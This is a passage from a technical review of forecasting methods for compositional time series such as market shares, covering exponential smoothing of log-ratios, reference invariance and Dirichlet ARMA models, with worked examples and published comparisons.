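A VAR of log-ratios soon needs more coefficients than a short record can support. Exponential smoothing needs only one smoothing weight, α, and a starting level for each log-ratio. *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) dates such methods to the 1950s and describes them as still the most popular in business and industry, although a statistical framework for their prediction intervals came much later.

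Smoothing also suits series that drift. A stationary VAR pulls its long-range forecasts back towards a fixed average, and a market in which one brand gradually displaces another has no such average. Brunsdon and Smith dealt with drift by modelling changes instead of levels. Smoothing does this implicitly. Eliminating the level from the two equations of its state-space form gives, for a log-ratio y:

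y(t) − y(t − 1) = e(t) − (1 − α) · e(t − 1)

The change in the series depends only on the latest two errors, so the modeled series does not tend to return to an average. Estima, a maker of statistical software, warns in its manual that when a real series does return to an average, smoothing without a trend forecasts very badly, especially at long horizons, because the forecast stays at the last smoothed level. Estima adds that richer models are likely to do better when there are enough data to fit them.

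### A smoothing step as a weighted geometric mean

Suppose the forecast was p and the new observation is x. Smoothing the log-ratio of part i to part D gives:

α · ln(xᵢ/x_D) + (1 − α) · ln(pᵢ/p_D) = ln( xᵢ^α pᵢ^(1−α) / (x_D^α p_D^(1−α)) )

The denominator on the right is the same for every part, so it cancels when the forecaster takes exponentials and closes. The new forecast is:

C( x₁^α p₁^(1−α), …, x_D^α p_D^(1−α) )

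This is a weighted geometric mean of the old forecast and the observation, part by part, followed by closure. In the notation of perturbation and powering it is (α ⊙ x) ⊕ ((1 − α) ⊙ p). Here is one step with α = 1/2:

| Brand | Old forecast | Observation | Geometric mean | New forecast | Smoothing the raw shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.316 | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.300 |
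| C | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.316 | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Brand B's forecast rises to 0.322 even though its observed share matched its previous forecast. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is below their ordinary average, so the products for A and C are too low, and closure then raises all three. If customers only moved from A to C, there is no reason to expect B to gain. Smoothing the raw shares with the same α for every brand leaves B at 0.300. The case for log-ratios is therefore stronger for trends and prediction intervals, where raw shares can go below 0 or above 1, than for a single smoothing step.

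The geometric mean also responds strongly to very low observations. If a brand's forecast is 0.05, its observed share is 0.001 and α is 0.3, the updated forecast before closure is 0.015, whereas a weighted arithmetic mean would give 0.035. A single observed zero would make every later forecast zero.

### Home loans and a nomination race

With only two parts, the method smooths the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). Koehler and colleagues combined a logistic transformation of this kind with the state-space form of exponential smoothing to model the fraction of new US home loans with adjustable rates. For example, if the forecast is 0.30, the observation is 0.10 and α is 1/2, the next forecast is 0.179. The choice of reference part doesn't affect the forecast here, because exchanging adjustable-rate and fixed-rate loans only changes the sign of the log-odds.

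Their other application, to the betting-market probabilities of four candidates for the 2008 Democratic nomination, needs three log-ratios. Log-ratios magnify small changes in prices near zero. A fall from 2 cents to 1 cent changes a candidate's log-odds by 0.70, about as much as a fall from 50 cents to 33, so small trades in a candidate with almost no chance can look like major news. For betting prices, α should be close to one if traders have already taken past news into account.

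### The multi-series innovations model

Snyder and colleagues developed smoothing for several log-ratios at once. A forerunner, de Silva, Hyndman and Snyder (2007), in *The vector innovation structural time series framework*, splits related series into components such as trends and seasonal effects, and represents all dependence over time through the equations for those components. In the simplest model of this type for shares, y(t) is the vector of D − 1 log-ratios and ℓ(t) is the vector of their levels:

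y(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + e(t)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + α · e(t), where e(t) is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ

The observation and state equations have the same form as for a single series. The errors e(t), also called innovations, appear in both equations, so each log-ratio has a single source of randomness.

The covariance matrix Σ is unrestricted. If the logarithms of all brands' sales had independent errors with the same variance, the errors of any two log-ratios would have a correlation of 1/2, because both include the reference brand's error. But brands may compete more closely with some rivals than with others, and an unrestricted Σ can reflect this. For fixed α and starting levels, Σ doesn't change the point forecasts of the log-ratios, but it changes which combinations of future shares are likely.

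To estimate α and the starting levels, the forecaster runs the smoothing rule through the data for each set of trial values, collects the one-step errors and computes their covariance matrix. If the errors are normal, the likelihood is highest where the determinant of this matrix is smallest. Changing the reference part doesn't change the determinant, so the estimate of α is the same with any reference.

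Estimators that treat one part specially can lose this property. *Invariant Estimators for Market Share Systems and their Finite Sample Behavior* describes this problem in marketing models that explain brand shares by prices and advertising. Analysts usually delete one brand's equation because the shares sum to one, then estimate the rest in two steps. If they delete the equation before the first step, the results usually depend on which brand they left out.

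More elaborate versions give each log-ratio a vector of states s, such as a level and a slope:

yᵢ(t) = w′ · sᵢ(t − 1) + eᵢ(t)

sᵢ(t) = F · sᵢ(t − 1) + g · eᵢ(t)

For a damped trend, Hyndman and colleagues use w = (1, φ) and an F with rows (1, φ) and (0, φ), while g holds the smoothing weights for the level and slope. The slope shrinks by a factor of φ each period. Damping matters for shares because an undamped trend in log-ratios eventually gives the entire market to the brand with the fastest relative growth. If the log-ratio of a brand to its reference rises by 0.1 a year, the ratio grows by a factor of 7.4 in 20 years. With φ = 0.9, it never grows by more than a factor of 2.5.

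### Why all log-ratios share one smoothing weight

It would seem natural to let each log-ratio have its own α. Suppose Brand C is the reference, and the weights are a for ln(A/C) and b for ln(B/C). If e₁ and e₂ are the two errors, the level of ln(A/B) changes by:

a · e₁ − b · e₂ = a · (e₁ − e₂) + (a − b) · e₂

The error in ln(A/B) is e₁ − e₂. Unless a = b, the update also contains the error in ln(B/C), so it isn't a smoothing rule for ln(A/B). Changing the reference from C to B with the matrix Z turns the diagonal weight matrix into one with rows (a, b − a) and (0, b). A forecaster who used B as the reference and gave each log-ratio its own weight could not arrive at this model.

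The effect can be large. For the forecast and observation in the table above, using C as the reference, with weights of 0.2 for ln(A/C) and 0.8 for ln(B/C), gives new shares of 0.50, 0.21 and 0.29 for A, B and C. Using B as the reference, with weights of 0.2 for ln(A/B) and 0.8 for ln(C/B), gives 0.37, 0.26 and 0.37. With C as the reference, the forecast ratio of A to B also moves the wrong way, rising from 1.67 to 2.4 although the observed ratio was 0.67.

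Snyder and colleagues prove that the forecasts of shares are reference invariant if and only if certain structural elements are common to all the series. In the equations above, these are w, F and g, which contain the smoothing weights and any damping factor. Sharing them is enough because subtracting the equations for ln(B/C) from those for ln(A/C) gives equations for ln(A/B) with the same w, F and g. The starting states and Σ can differ freely, because they change with the reference in the same way as the data.

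The requirement applies to models in which each log-ratio responds only to its own errors. A full matrix of smoothing weights would also be invariant, for the same reason that a full VAR is, but with ten brands it would have 81 entries instead of one. The shared α is a restriction that still holds when the reference changes, unlike the zeros that Brunsdon and Smith placed in their matrices.

Sharing α also restores the coherence that a log-ratio VAR lacks. The forecast ratio of A to B depends only on past ratios of A to B, so an analyst who has data on just those two brands and uses the same α will forecast the same ratio. However, Brand C's history can improve the forecast of that ratio only through its effect on the estimate of α.

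### The cost of a common speed

A shared α makes every log-ratio adapt at the same speed, which is a poor fit when some shares are much noisier than others. In a simple random sample of 1,000 voters, the standard error is about 4% of a 40% share and about 16% of a 4% share. If the true support of both parties moves by similar percentages, more of the small party's apparent movement is sampling noise, so a forecaster should give its new readings less weight. In a car market, a recently launched brand may need a much higher α than its older rivals.

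Sharing can still help when the series are short, because a weight estimated separately from a few dozen observations is imprecise. *Cross-Learning* (2023) applies this idea to retail sales, where demand for one item at several shops may have a common seasonal pattern. It compares models in which the series share their smoothing parameters, starting values or components, and the method did well on Walmart sales for both point forecasts and intervals. A retailer can drop the sharing if it doesn't suit the data, but a forecaster of market shares who drops it has to either accept forecasts that depend on the reference brand or estimate a larger model.

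### Brands that enter or leave

Snyder and colleagues adapt their estimation method to series that start late or finish early, such as those of new and withdrawn products. Recording a new brand's share as zero in the years before its launch would make its log-ratio undefined. The log-ratio can be treated as missing for those years, with each year's likelihood covering only the brands then on sale. Software for these models often handles missing values already. For example, tsmodels' *The Innovations State Space Model* describes a package that does so automatically through the state-space form.

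Suppose the forecast for three brands is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a fourth brand enters with 10% of the market, leaving the others with 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The ratios among the old brands match the forecast, so their log-ratio levels don't change. If the new brand's level starts at its first observed log-ratio, the next forecast is 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.10. Smoothing the raw shares with α = 1/2, with the new brand starting at zero, would forecast only 0.05 for the new brand.

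This shortcut works because the old brands' ratios were forecast without error. When there are forecast errors, setting the new level equal to the first observed log-ratio makes the forecasts depend on the choice of reference. Estimating that level by maximum likelihood with the other parameters avoids this. Because the brands share α, the new brand can use the value estimated from its older rivals, but its entries in Σ remain uncertain until it has been on sale for some years. Snyder and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Peter Schmidt on the related problem of estimating systems of regressions whose series have unequal lengths.

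When a brand leaves, the forecaster drops its log-ratio and rescales the remaining shares to sum to one. If Brand C leaves a market where A has 0.50, B has 0.30 and C has 0.20, the forecasts for A and B become 0.625 and 0.375. This assumes that C's customers divide between A and B in proportion to their existing shares. If most of them prefer B, the forecast will be wrong until new data correct it. The forecaster also has to know about the launch or withdrawal in advance, since the smoothing equations don't predict it.

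Opinion polls have similar gaps for a different reason. *Handling Compositional Time Series with Varying Number of Parts* uses Swedish polls in which different organizations report different parties, and estimates the shares of the unreported ones. This makes sense for a party that had support but did not appear in the published figures, but not for a car brand before its launch, which has no share to estimate.

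### Simulating the future shares

The smoothing model gives normal distributions for future log-ratios, but a single brand's share depends on all the log-ratios at once. A brand can gain on the reference and still lose share if a third brand gains faster. Snyder and colleagues therefore approximate the distribution of future shares by simulation, which goes as follows:

1. Draw an error vector from the normal distribution with covariance Σ and add it to the current levels, which gives simulated log-ratios for the next period.
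2. Update the levels with the same errors, and repeat for as many periods as necessary.
3. Convert the log-ratios in every period into shares.
4. Repeat the whole process several thousand times.

A 95% interval for a brand's share in a given year runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its simulated shares. The fraction of simulations in which the share ends above its current level estimates the probability that it will rise, which Snyder and colleagues list among the method's uses. Every simulated composition has only positive parts and sums to one. The limits for individual brands don't sum to one and don't need to, since the brands won't all reach their upper limits together.

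The intervals widen with the horizon. In the model without a trend, the covariance matrix of the log-ratio errors h periods ahead is Σ · (1 + (h − 1)α²). For a market with two parts, the intervals can be calculated without simulation. Suppose a brand has a forecast share of 0.05, its log-odds have a one-year standard error of 0.3, and α is 1/2. The 95% interval runs from 0.028 to 0.087 one year ahead and from 0.018 to 0.132 ten years ahead. Both intervals stay above zero and extend further above the forecast than below it.

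These calculations treat α and Σ as known, so the intervals will tend to be too narrow when the data are few. Boonen, Guillen and Santolino (2018), in *Forecasting compositional risk allocations*, account for uncertainty in the coefficients of a VAR of ilr coordinates, which they fit to the proportions of a portfolio's risk that come from three stock indices. In each simulation, they draw the VAR coefficients from their estimated distribution and then draw the errors. A forecaster could treat α in the same way.

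### Evidence from the car market

The US car market, which Snyder and colleagues use as their example, suits the model because it has a short yearly record, shares that drift, and brands that come and go. But the paper's abstract presents the application as an illustration and reports no gain in accuracy over a VAR or smoothing the raw shares. The argument there rests on properties such as invariance and having few parameters, which don't guarantee better forecasts.

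De Silva reports that a multi-series innovations model forecast US macroeconomic data relatively accurately. This mildly supports smoothing several series together, but because the series were not shares, it provides little evidence on whether to smooth log-ratios.

### Quintana and West's Bayesian model

José Quintana and Mike West had published a model with much of the same structure in 1988. Larrosa (2005), in *Compositional Time Series Past and Present*, gives its equations and describes its results on the composition of Mexican imports as very good. Quintana and West used clr coordinates, whereas Brunsdon and Smith used the alr. Barceló-Vidal, Aguilar and Martín-Fernández, in *The Time Series Analysis of Continuous Proportions*, wrote that they knew of no published comparison of the two transforms in forecasting. For models with a shared structure, one can show algebraically that both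 transforms give the same forecasts of shares.

The full model is a regression whose coefficients change over time. With no explanatory variables except a constant, it reduces to:

y(t) = θ(t) + e(t), where e(t) has covariance v · Σ

θ(t) = θ(t − 1) + f(t), where f(t) has covariance W(t) · Σ

Here θ(t) is the hidden level of the log-ratios. Unlike the innovations model, this model has two sources of randomness, because the level has its own error f(t). In the Bayesian approach, the forecaster starts with probability distributions for the level and for Σ, and revises both after each observation.

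The forecaster controls the speed of adaptation with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If C(t − 1) · Σ is the uncertainty about the level after the last observation, the model sets W(t) = C(t − 1) · (1/δ − 1), so that the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1/δ before the next observation. With δ = 1 the level never changes. Lower values let it move more, and a forecaster can lower δ temporarily when an outside event, such as a change in trade policy, is likely to disrupt the shares.

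After each observation, the estimated level moves a fraction k(t) of the way towards the new data:

k(t) = (C(t − 1)/δ) / (C(t − 1)/δ + v)

Σ multiplies both variances, so it cancels and the fraction is the same for every log-ratio. In the long run the fraction settles at 1 − δ, so a discount factor of 0.9 ends up as exponential smoothing with α = 0.1. The early fractions are larger. If the forecaster starts with almost no idea of the level, they are about 1, 0.53, 0.37 and 0.29 for the first four observations, so the model adapts quickly to a short series without a separately estimated starting level.

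Quintana and West handled the singular covariance matrix of the clr coordinates with a matrix that subtracts the mean logarithm from each logarithm. Larrosa points out that this changes the level and Σ but leaves v, W and C unchanged. The same reasoning shows that the model's forecasts don't depend on a reference part. The shared structure in Quintana and West's 1988 model was sufficient for this invariance, and Snyder and colleagues later proved that such a structure is also necessary in the smoothing models they consider.

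### Different speeds when the noise is known

A state-space model can let log-ratios adapt at different speeds and still be reference invariant if the two sources of randomness have separate covariance matrices. Let P be the covariance matrix of the uncertainty about the level just before an observation, and V that of the measurement error. The fraction k(t) then becomes a matrix:

K = P · (P + V)⁻¹

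Under a new reference, P becomes ZPZ′ and V becomes ZVZ′, so K becomes ZKZ⁻¹, as invariance requires. If V is larger for a small party, the model gives its new readings less weight. But V has 45 separate entries when there are ten parts, and measurement error is hard to distinguish from real movement in a short series.

Surveys ease this difficulty because their sample size and design give an estimate of V before any model is fitted. *Modelling compositional time series from repeated surveys* takes this approach, combining alr coordinates with a state-space model that allows for sampling error, so a poll of 500 people moves the estimates less than a poll of 2,000.

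Raw counts can be modeled more exactly with a multinomial logistic-normal model, which treats them as random samples from hidden compositions whose log-ratios follow a dynamic model like Quintana and West's. Zero counts cause no difficulty because the hidden shares are still positive. But the counts are no longer normally distributed, so the simple updating formulas don't apply. According to *Scalable Inference for Bayesian Multinomial Logistic-Normal Dynamic Linear Models*, the computing burden has limited the use of such models, and the paper offers a faster approximation called Fenrir.

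## Dirichlet models that forecast the shares directly

Log-ratio models put a normal distribution on transformed shares and convert the results back. A forecaster can instead put a distribution, usually the Dirichlet, on the shares themselves, so that every forecast is valid by construction. The Dirichlet's parameters include each part's mean share, which simply inverting a log-ratio forecast doesn't give. It also describes the spread of all the parts with one number, whereas a log-ratio VAR with ten parts needs a covariance matrix with 45 distinct entries.

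### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution over D parts has mean shares m₁, …, m_D, which sum to one, and a concentration τ, which can be any positive number. Its density is:

f(x) = Γ(τ) / [Γ(τm₁) · … · Γ(τm_D)] · x₁^(τm₁ − 1) · … · x_D^(τm_D − 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, and the fraction in front makes the total probability one. Many authors write αᵢ for the product τmᵢ, so that the α's sum to the concentration. The mean, variance and covariance are:

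mean(xᵢ) = mᵢ

var(xᵢ) = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (τ + 1)

cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −mᵢmⱼ / (τ + 1)

A higher concentration keeps compositions closer to the mean:

| Brand | Mean share | Standard deviation, τ = 50 | Standard deviation, τ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.011 |

The correlations are −0.73 for A and B, −0.42 for A and C, and −0.31 for B and C. They do not depend on the concentration, so the forecaster cannot adjust them without changing the mean shares.

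This rigidity arises because dividing independent gamma-distributed amounts with a common scale by their total gives a Dirichlet composition, so the parts depend on each other only through that total. Zheng and Chen cite Aitchison's 1986 book for the view that this structure makes the Dirichlet unsuitable for samples of unrelated compositions. They reply that it is more useful as a conditional distribution for the next composition given the past, because its mean can then change every period.

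### A Dirichlet model with a hidden state

Grunwald, Raftery and Guttorp took this step in *Time Series of Continuous Proportions* (1993). As Zheng and Chen describe their state-space model, each observation has a Dirichlet distribution given a hidden state, and the state follows the distribution that is conjugate to the Dirichlet. Conjugate means that the distribution keeps its form after the forecaster updates it with new data. For the Dirichlet parameters α, a conjugate density is proportional to:

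exp(a₁α₁ + … + a_Dα_D) · [Γ(α₁ + … + α_D) / (Γ(α₁) · … · Γ(α_D))]^b

Multiplying this by the Dirichlet density of a new composition x adds ln xᵢ to each aᵢ and 1 to b, so b measures the amount of evidence so far. If the state changes over time, the forecaster also has to discount old evidence between observations, as Quintana and West did for log-ratios.

The forecast averages many Dirichlet distributions, one for each possible state, so it isn't a Dirichlet itself and need not have the same correlations.

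### The Dirichlet ARMA model

Zheng and Chen removed the hidden state. In their model, past shares determine the Dirichlet parameters exactly. Let y(t) be the vector of additive log-ratios, with the last part as the reference, and let η(t) be its expected value given the past. With one lag of each kind, the recursion is:

η(t) = A₀ + A₁ · y(t − 1) + B₁ · η(t − 1)

Writing e(t) for the error y(t) − η(t) turns this into an ordinary VARMA model:

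y(t) = A₀ + (A₁ + B₁) · y(t − 1) + e(t) − B₁ · e(t − 1)

The errors average zero given the past, but they are not normal, because the shares have a Dirichlet distribution. The forecaster therefore needs a formula that connects the expected log-ratios to the Dirichlet parameters:

ηᵢ(t) = ψ(αᵢ(t)) − ψ(α_D(t))

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For large α it is close to ln α − 1/(2α). Zheng and Chen prove that, for a given concentration, exactly one set of positive α's fits any vector of expected log-ratios. That solution has no closed form, so it has to be found numerically for every period.

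Suppose the concentration is 20 and the recursion gives expected log-ratios of 1.329 for A to C and 0.950 for B to C. The matching α's are 10, 7 and 3, and dividing them by 20 gives mean shares of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. Inverting the log-ratios directly would give 0.513, 0.351 and 0.136, which understates Brand C's mean share by more than a percentage point. The Dirichlet mean is exact for one step ahead. Longer horizons require simulation, because later parameters depend on shares not yet observed.

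The model also determines the spread of the log-ratio errors. With ψ′ for the derivative of ψ, which is roughly 1/α when α is large:

var(eᵢ) = ψ′(αᵢ) + ψ′(α_D) and cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) = ψ′(α_D)

In a Dirichlet model, a brand's log-ratio becomes noisier as its share shrinks, even if the concentration stays the same, whereas a log-ratio VAR usually keeps the error covariance constant. Zheng and Chen show that the alr and clr versions of the Dirichlet model are the same model with different coefficients, so the choice of reference part does not affect the forecasts.

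### Errors that do not average zero

A simpler link would set η(t) equal to the log-ratio of the mean shares, which has an easy inverse. This is how an earlier family of models, the generalized ARMA models of Benjamin, Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2003), would extend to compositions. The trouble is that the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. In the example above, the log-ratio of A's mean share to C's is ln(0.50/0.15) = 1.204, but the average log-ratio is 1.329. The error y(t) − η(t) would therefore average 0.125 instead of zero. In general the average error is approximately:

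(1/(2τ)) · (1/m_D − 1/mᵢ)

With a concentration of 1,000, the average error in the example falls to 0.002. At low concentrations, the average error spuriously shifts the forecasts of any model with moving-average terms, because those terms carry past errors into the next forecast.

### Simulated series

Zheng and Chen tested three ways of fitting the model on simulated three-part series. One maximizes the exact likelihood with the digamma link. Another replaces that link with the log-ratio of the mean. The third treats the log-ratio errors as normal with constant variance, so it amounts to fitting an ordinary log-ratio VAR. They simulated 500 series for each combination of three lengths and three concentrations. These are the average estimates of a persistence coefficient whose true value was 0.95:

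| Concentration | Length | Exact likelihood | Log-ratio of the mean | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.905 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.927 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.942 | 0.839 | 0.845 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.907 | 0.862 | 0.872 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.927 | 0.877 | 0.890 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.943 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.929 |
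| 1,000 | 500 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.942 |

At a concentration of 1,000 the methods hardly differ. At 50 the normal fit makes shocks fade much too fast. Ignoring the small cross effects, a shock loses half its size in about 13 periods when the coefficient is 0.95 and in about four when it is 0.845. Zheng and Chen say that the normal fit is consistent under mild conditions, meaning that its estimates approach the truth as the series grows, but at a concentration of 50 its estimate barely moves between 200 and 500 observations. (They label the spread of the estimates as root mean squared error, but some of the figures are smaller than the bias, so they are probably standard deviations.)

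They also reversed the test by simulating 500 series of 500 observations from a log-ratio VAR with normal errors. Both models gave a persistence coefficient of 0.942, and their sums of squared errors for the three shares differed by less than 0.03%. The Dirichlet model used one parameter for the spread, compared with three for the VAR. However, this was an easy case for the Dirichlet because the log-ratio errors had a standard deviation of only 0.05, which gave a fitted concentration of about 2,540, and the comparison covered fitted means but not prediction intervals.

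### British expenditure shares

Zheng and Chen then fitted both models, each with two lags, to the shares of consumption, investment, government spending and exports in Britain's gross final expenditure. The data cover 236 quarters from 1955 to 2013.

| Part | Squared error, Dirichlet (thousandths) | Squared error, log-ratio VAR (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 5.192 | 5.196 |
| Investment | 3.633 | 3.635 |
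| Government | 1.844 | 1.846 |
| Exports | 7.544 | 7.557 |

The Dirichlet model's errors are smaller for every part, but by less than 0.2%, and these are errors on the data used to fit the models. The simulations suggest little difference between the models at the estimated concentration of 8,159.

The published log-likelihoods, 2,882 for the Dirichlet and 1,513 for the VAR, are not comparable, because the first is for a density over shares and the second is for a density over log-ratios. Converting the VAR's figure to the scale of shares means subtracting ln(x₁x₂x₃x₄) for each quarter, which raises it because the logarithm is negative. Over the 234 quarters with complete lags, this correction exceeds the gap of 1,369 if consumption averages more than about 44% of expenditure. Consumption is usually about half of expenditure in Britain, so the VAR probably has the higher likelihood. Since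 the two models predict the shares almost equally well, the VAR's advantage would have to come from its more flexible error covariance.

### Bayesian versions

Katz, Brusch and Weiss brought Bayesian estimation to the Dirichlet ARMA model in *A Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Moving Average Model for Forecasting Lead Times* (2024). A lead time is the time between a booking and the stay, and the model forecasts the fraction of bookings with each lead time. Future shares are simulated from many draws of the coefficients, so the forecast intervals reflect uncertainty about the coefficients as well as future noise. The Dirichlet concentration can depend on the season or other known variables.

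This version uses the simple link, the log-ratio of the mean, so its moving-average errors don't average to zero. In *Centered-Innovation MA for Bayesian Dirichlet ARMA*, first posted in 2025, Katz (2026) subtracts their expected value, which the digamma function gives directly. This keeps the link easy to invert and avoids solving for the α's numerically. Katz proves that, with the same coefficients and data, the difference between the corrected recursion and Zheng and Chen's shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, provided no mean share comes too close to zero and the moving-average terms are stable.

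Katz tested the correction on the weekly shares of cash, securities, loans and other assets held by US commercial banks from October 2015 to October 2025. He refitted the model with and without the correction at 104 dates and forecast one week ahead each time. The root mean squared errors were the same to four digits, and the 95% intervals for individual shares covered 95.7% of outcomes with the correction and 95.4% without it. Little difference was expected because the concentration stayed above about 80.

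The correction did make the computation more reliable when loans were the reference part. Uncorrected fits produced 446 divergent transitions, which are warnings that the algorithm is not sampling the distribution accurately, while corrected fits produced 34. But 211 of the 446 came from a single date. With cash as the reference, uncorrected fits produced 29 and corrected fits 28.

### Concentration that changes over time

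Markets can be calm for months and then erratic for weeks. Katz and Weiss (2025), in *A Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Conditional Heteroskedasticity Model for Forecasting Currency Shares*, let the concentration respond to recent errors. With one lag and no seasonal terms, the rule is:

ln τ(t) = c + a · (ln τ(t − 1) − c) + b · (sum of squared log-ratio errors at t − 1)

If b is negative, a large error lowers the next period's concentration and widens the forecast. The value of a determines how long the effect lasts.

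Their data are the daily shares of currencies in Airbnb's fees from 2017 to 2020, in four regions with six parts each. They forecast the last 92 days of 2020. The table adds up the mean absolute errors of the six parts, in percentage points:

| Region | Dirichlet, responsive concentration | Dirichlet, seasonal concentration | Log-ratio VARMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.84 | 7.65 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 13.55 | 14.71 | 17.13 |
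| 3 | 16.23 | 20.17 | 23.70 |
| 4 | 11.21 | 15.25 | 16.53 |

The responsive model did best in all four regions. Its concentration affects point forecasts as well as intervals, because observations from erratic periods get less weight in estimating the coefficients. Its 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow, covering between 87% and 92% of outcomes. The Dirichlet model with a purely seasonal concentration did worse than the log-ratio model in Region 1 and better in the other three, so using a Dirichlet distribution did not by itself guarantee an improvement.

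All four regions share one test period, during the pandemic, so their results are closer to one trial than four. Katz and Weiss also simulated five-part compositions with misreported observations or temporary shifts. In those simulations, the responsive model's root mean squared error was only 0.2% to 1.3% below the runner-up's.

The study also included a log-ratio model with changing coefficients, which often ranked second. But in Regions 1 and 3, its published errors are about 0.875 times those of the ordinary log-ratio model for every currency, to within rounding. Two separately fitted models would rarely produce such a constant ratio, so comparisons with this model in those regions are unreliable.

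Katz and Maierhofer (2025), in *Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix*, forecast the monthly shares of seven renewable energy sources up to a year ahead, from 61 starting dates between January 2019 and January 2024. They compared a Dirichlet model with a log-ratio VAR that had the same two lags and seasonal terms. The two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate for the first eight months, and their Aitchison errors stayed within 0.02 units of each other after that. The Dirichlet model did better on a score for the whole forecast distribution, where lower is better. Its one-month score was about a quarter below the VAR's.

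However, the Dirichlet's concentration varied with the season while the VAR's error covariance was constant, so the gain may come from letting the spread vary by season rather than from the Dirichlet. The other two comparison methods, repeating the latest mix and repeating last year's, had no spread, which puts them at a disadvantage on a score that improves with realistic uncertainty.

### Structural breaks

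When the pandemic moved bookings towards shorter lead times, it changed the average to which an ARMA model expects the shares to return. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, adds a gradual shift to the centre of the log-ratios:

centre(t) = b + Δ · w(t) · v

The vector v determines which parts gain and which lose, and Δ determines the size of the change. The weight w(t) is zero before a known break date, then rises towards one along an S-shaped curve. The model estimates the curve's timing and steepness.

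Katz compared this model with two other Dirichlet models, one that shifts to a new level all at once and one that has no term for the break. The lead-time data divide bookings in four world regions into ten parts, from those for the same month to those nine or more months ahead. The table gives results for 28 one-month forecasts between July 2020 and January 2021.

| Model | Mean Aitchison distance | Coverage of 80% intervals |
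|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.209 | 53.6% |
| Sudden jump | 0.932 | 66.1% |
| Gradual shift | 0.921 | 79.6% |

The gradual shift barely improved the point forecasts but made the intervals far more reliable. Six months ahead, the sudden jump had a smaller distance than the gradual shift (0.664 against 0.768), but this comparison is based on only eight forecasts.

The gradual model did less well on lengths of stay, where the share of stays of 28 nights or more jumped in 2020 and then partly fell back. The model can't follow a reversal because w(t) can only rise. Its mean distance over 21 forecasts was 0.247, against 0.212 for the sudden-jump model. Coverage was close to nominal for both models' intervals.

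Katz's main version gives each ilr coordinate its own lag coefficients and ignores the past values of the others. A version with full coefficient matrices added 144 parameters and did much worse on lead times, with a distance of 1.461 and coverage of 44.6%. So although a Dirichlet replaces the error covariance matrix with one number, it doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed to model how each part affects the others over time. Katz acknowledges that, because of the main version's restriction, a different set of ilr axes would give a different model. Snyder and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every log-ratio the same smoothing weight. Katz didn't test any log-ratio model with normal errors here, so the results show the value of modelling the break but not of choosing a Dirichlet.

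### Where tourists come from

In *Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Guest Origin Markets in Platform Bookings* (Katz, 2026), the parts are guests' home countries. Each of four destination regions has eight parts, one for each of the seven largest countries of origin and one for the rest. The data are monthly, by date of booking, from 2017 to 2025. Katz forecast one to six months ahead from 14 starting dates. The table gives the mean absolute error per part in percentage points. The seasonal ARIMA model is an ARMA model of changes in the series, with seasonal terms.

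| Method | Europe, Middle East and Africa | North America | Asia-Pacific | Latin America | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet ARMA | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Seasonal ARIMA of log-ratios | 0.65 | 0.22 | 1.88 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Exponential smoothing of log-ratios | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Latest observation | 0.82 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Twelve-month average | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.32 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
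| Same month last year | 0.77 | 0.35 | 3.23 | 1.10 | 1.36 |

A different method was most accurate in each region, and exponential smoothing had the lowest average error. The Dirichlet model was most accurate in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its error was 27% lower than that of a forecast that repeats the latest observation. Katz attributes this to the region's many medium-sized countries of origin, which give a model of changing shares more to predict than in North America, where Americans make over 80% of bookings.

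In the Dirichlet model's best region, its lead over seasonal ARIMA was not quite significant (p = 0.058). That p-value may be too low, because forecasts from the same starting date share many shocks and the test allows for correlation over only one step.

Katz points out that the comparison includes no multivariate log-ratio model, such as a VAR, and no state-space model with normal log-ratio errors. The Dirichlet ARMA was therefore the only method that could use one country's past to predict another's share. Its success in Europe, the Middle East and Africa could come from that ability, from the Dirichlet distribution or from the seasonal concentration, and the study does not test these separately.

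### Negative covariance between parts

The main objection to the Dirichlet is that it makes the covariance between every pair of parts negative. Every composition has some negative covariances, but not necessarily between every pair. Suppose a wet month raises hydropower's share while the other sources keep the same ratios to each other. Wind, solar and wood lose share together, so their covariances with each other are positive. Katz and Weiss acknowledge that the Dirichlet rules out this pattern within a period.

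The usual reply is that the mean changes over time and can supply the missing dependence. The covariance over a long record has two components:

cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average(mᵢmⱼ / (τ + 1)) + cov(mᵢ, mⱼ)

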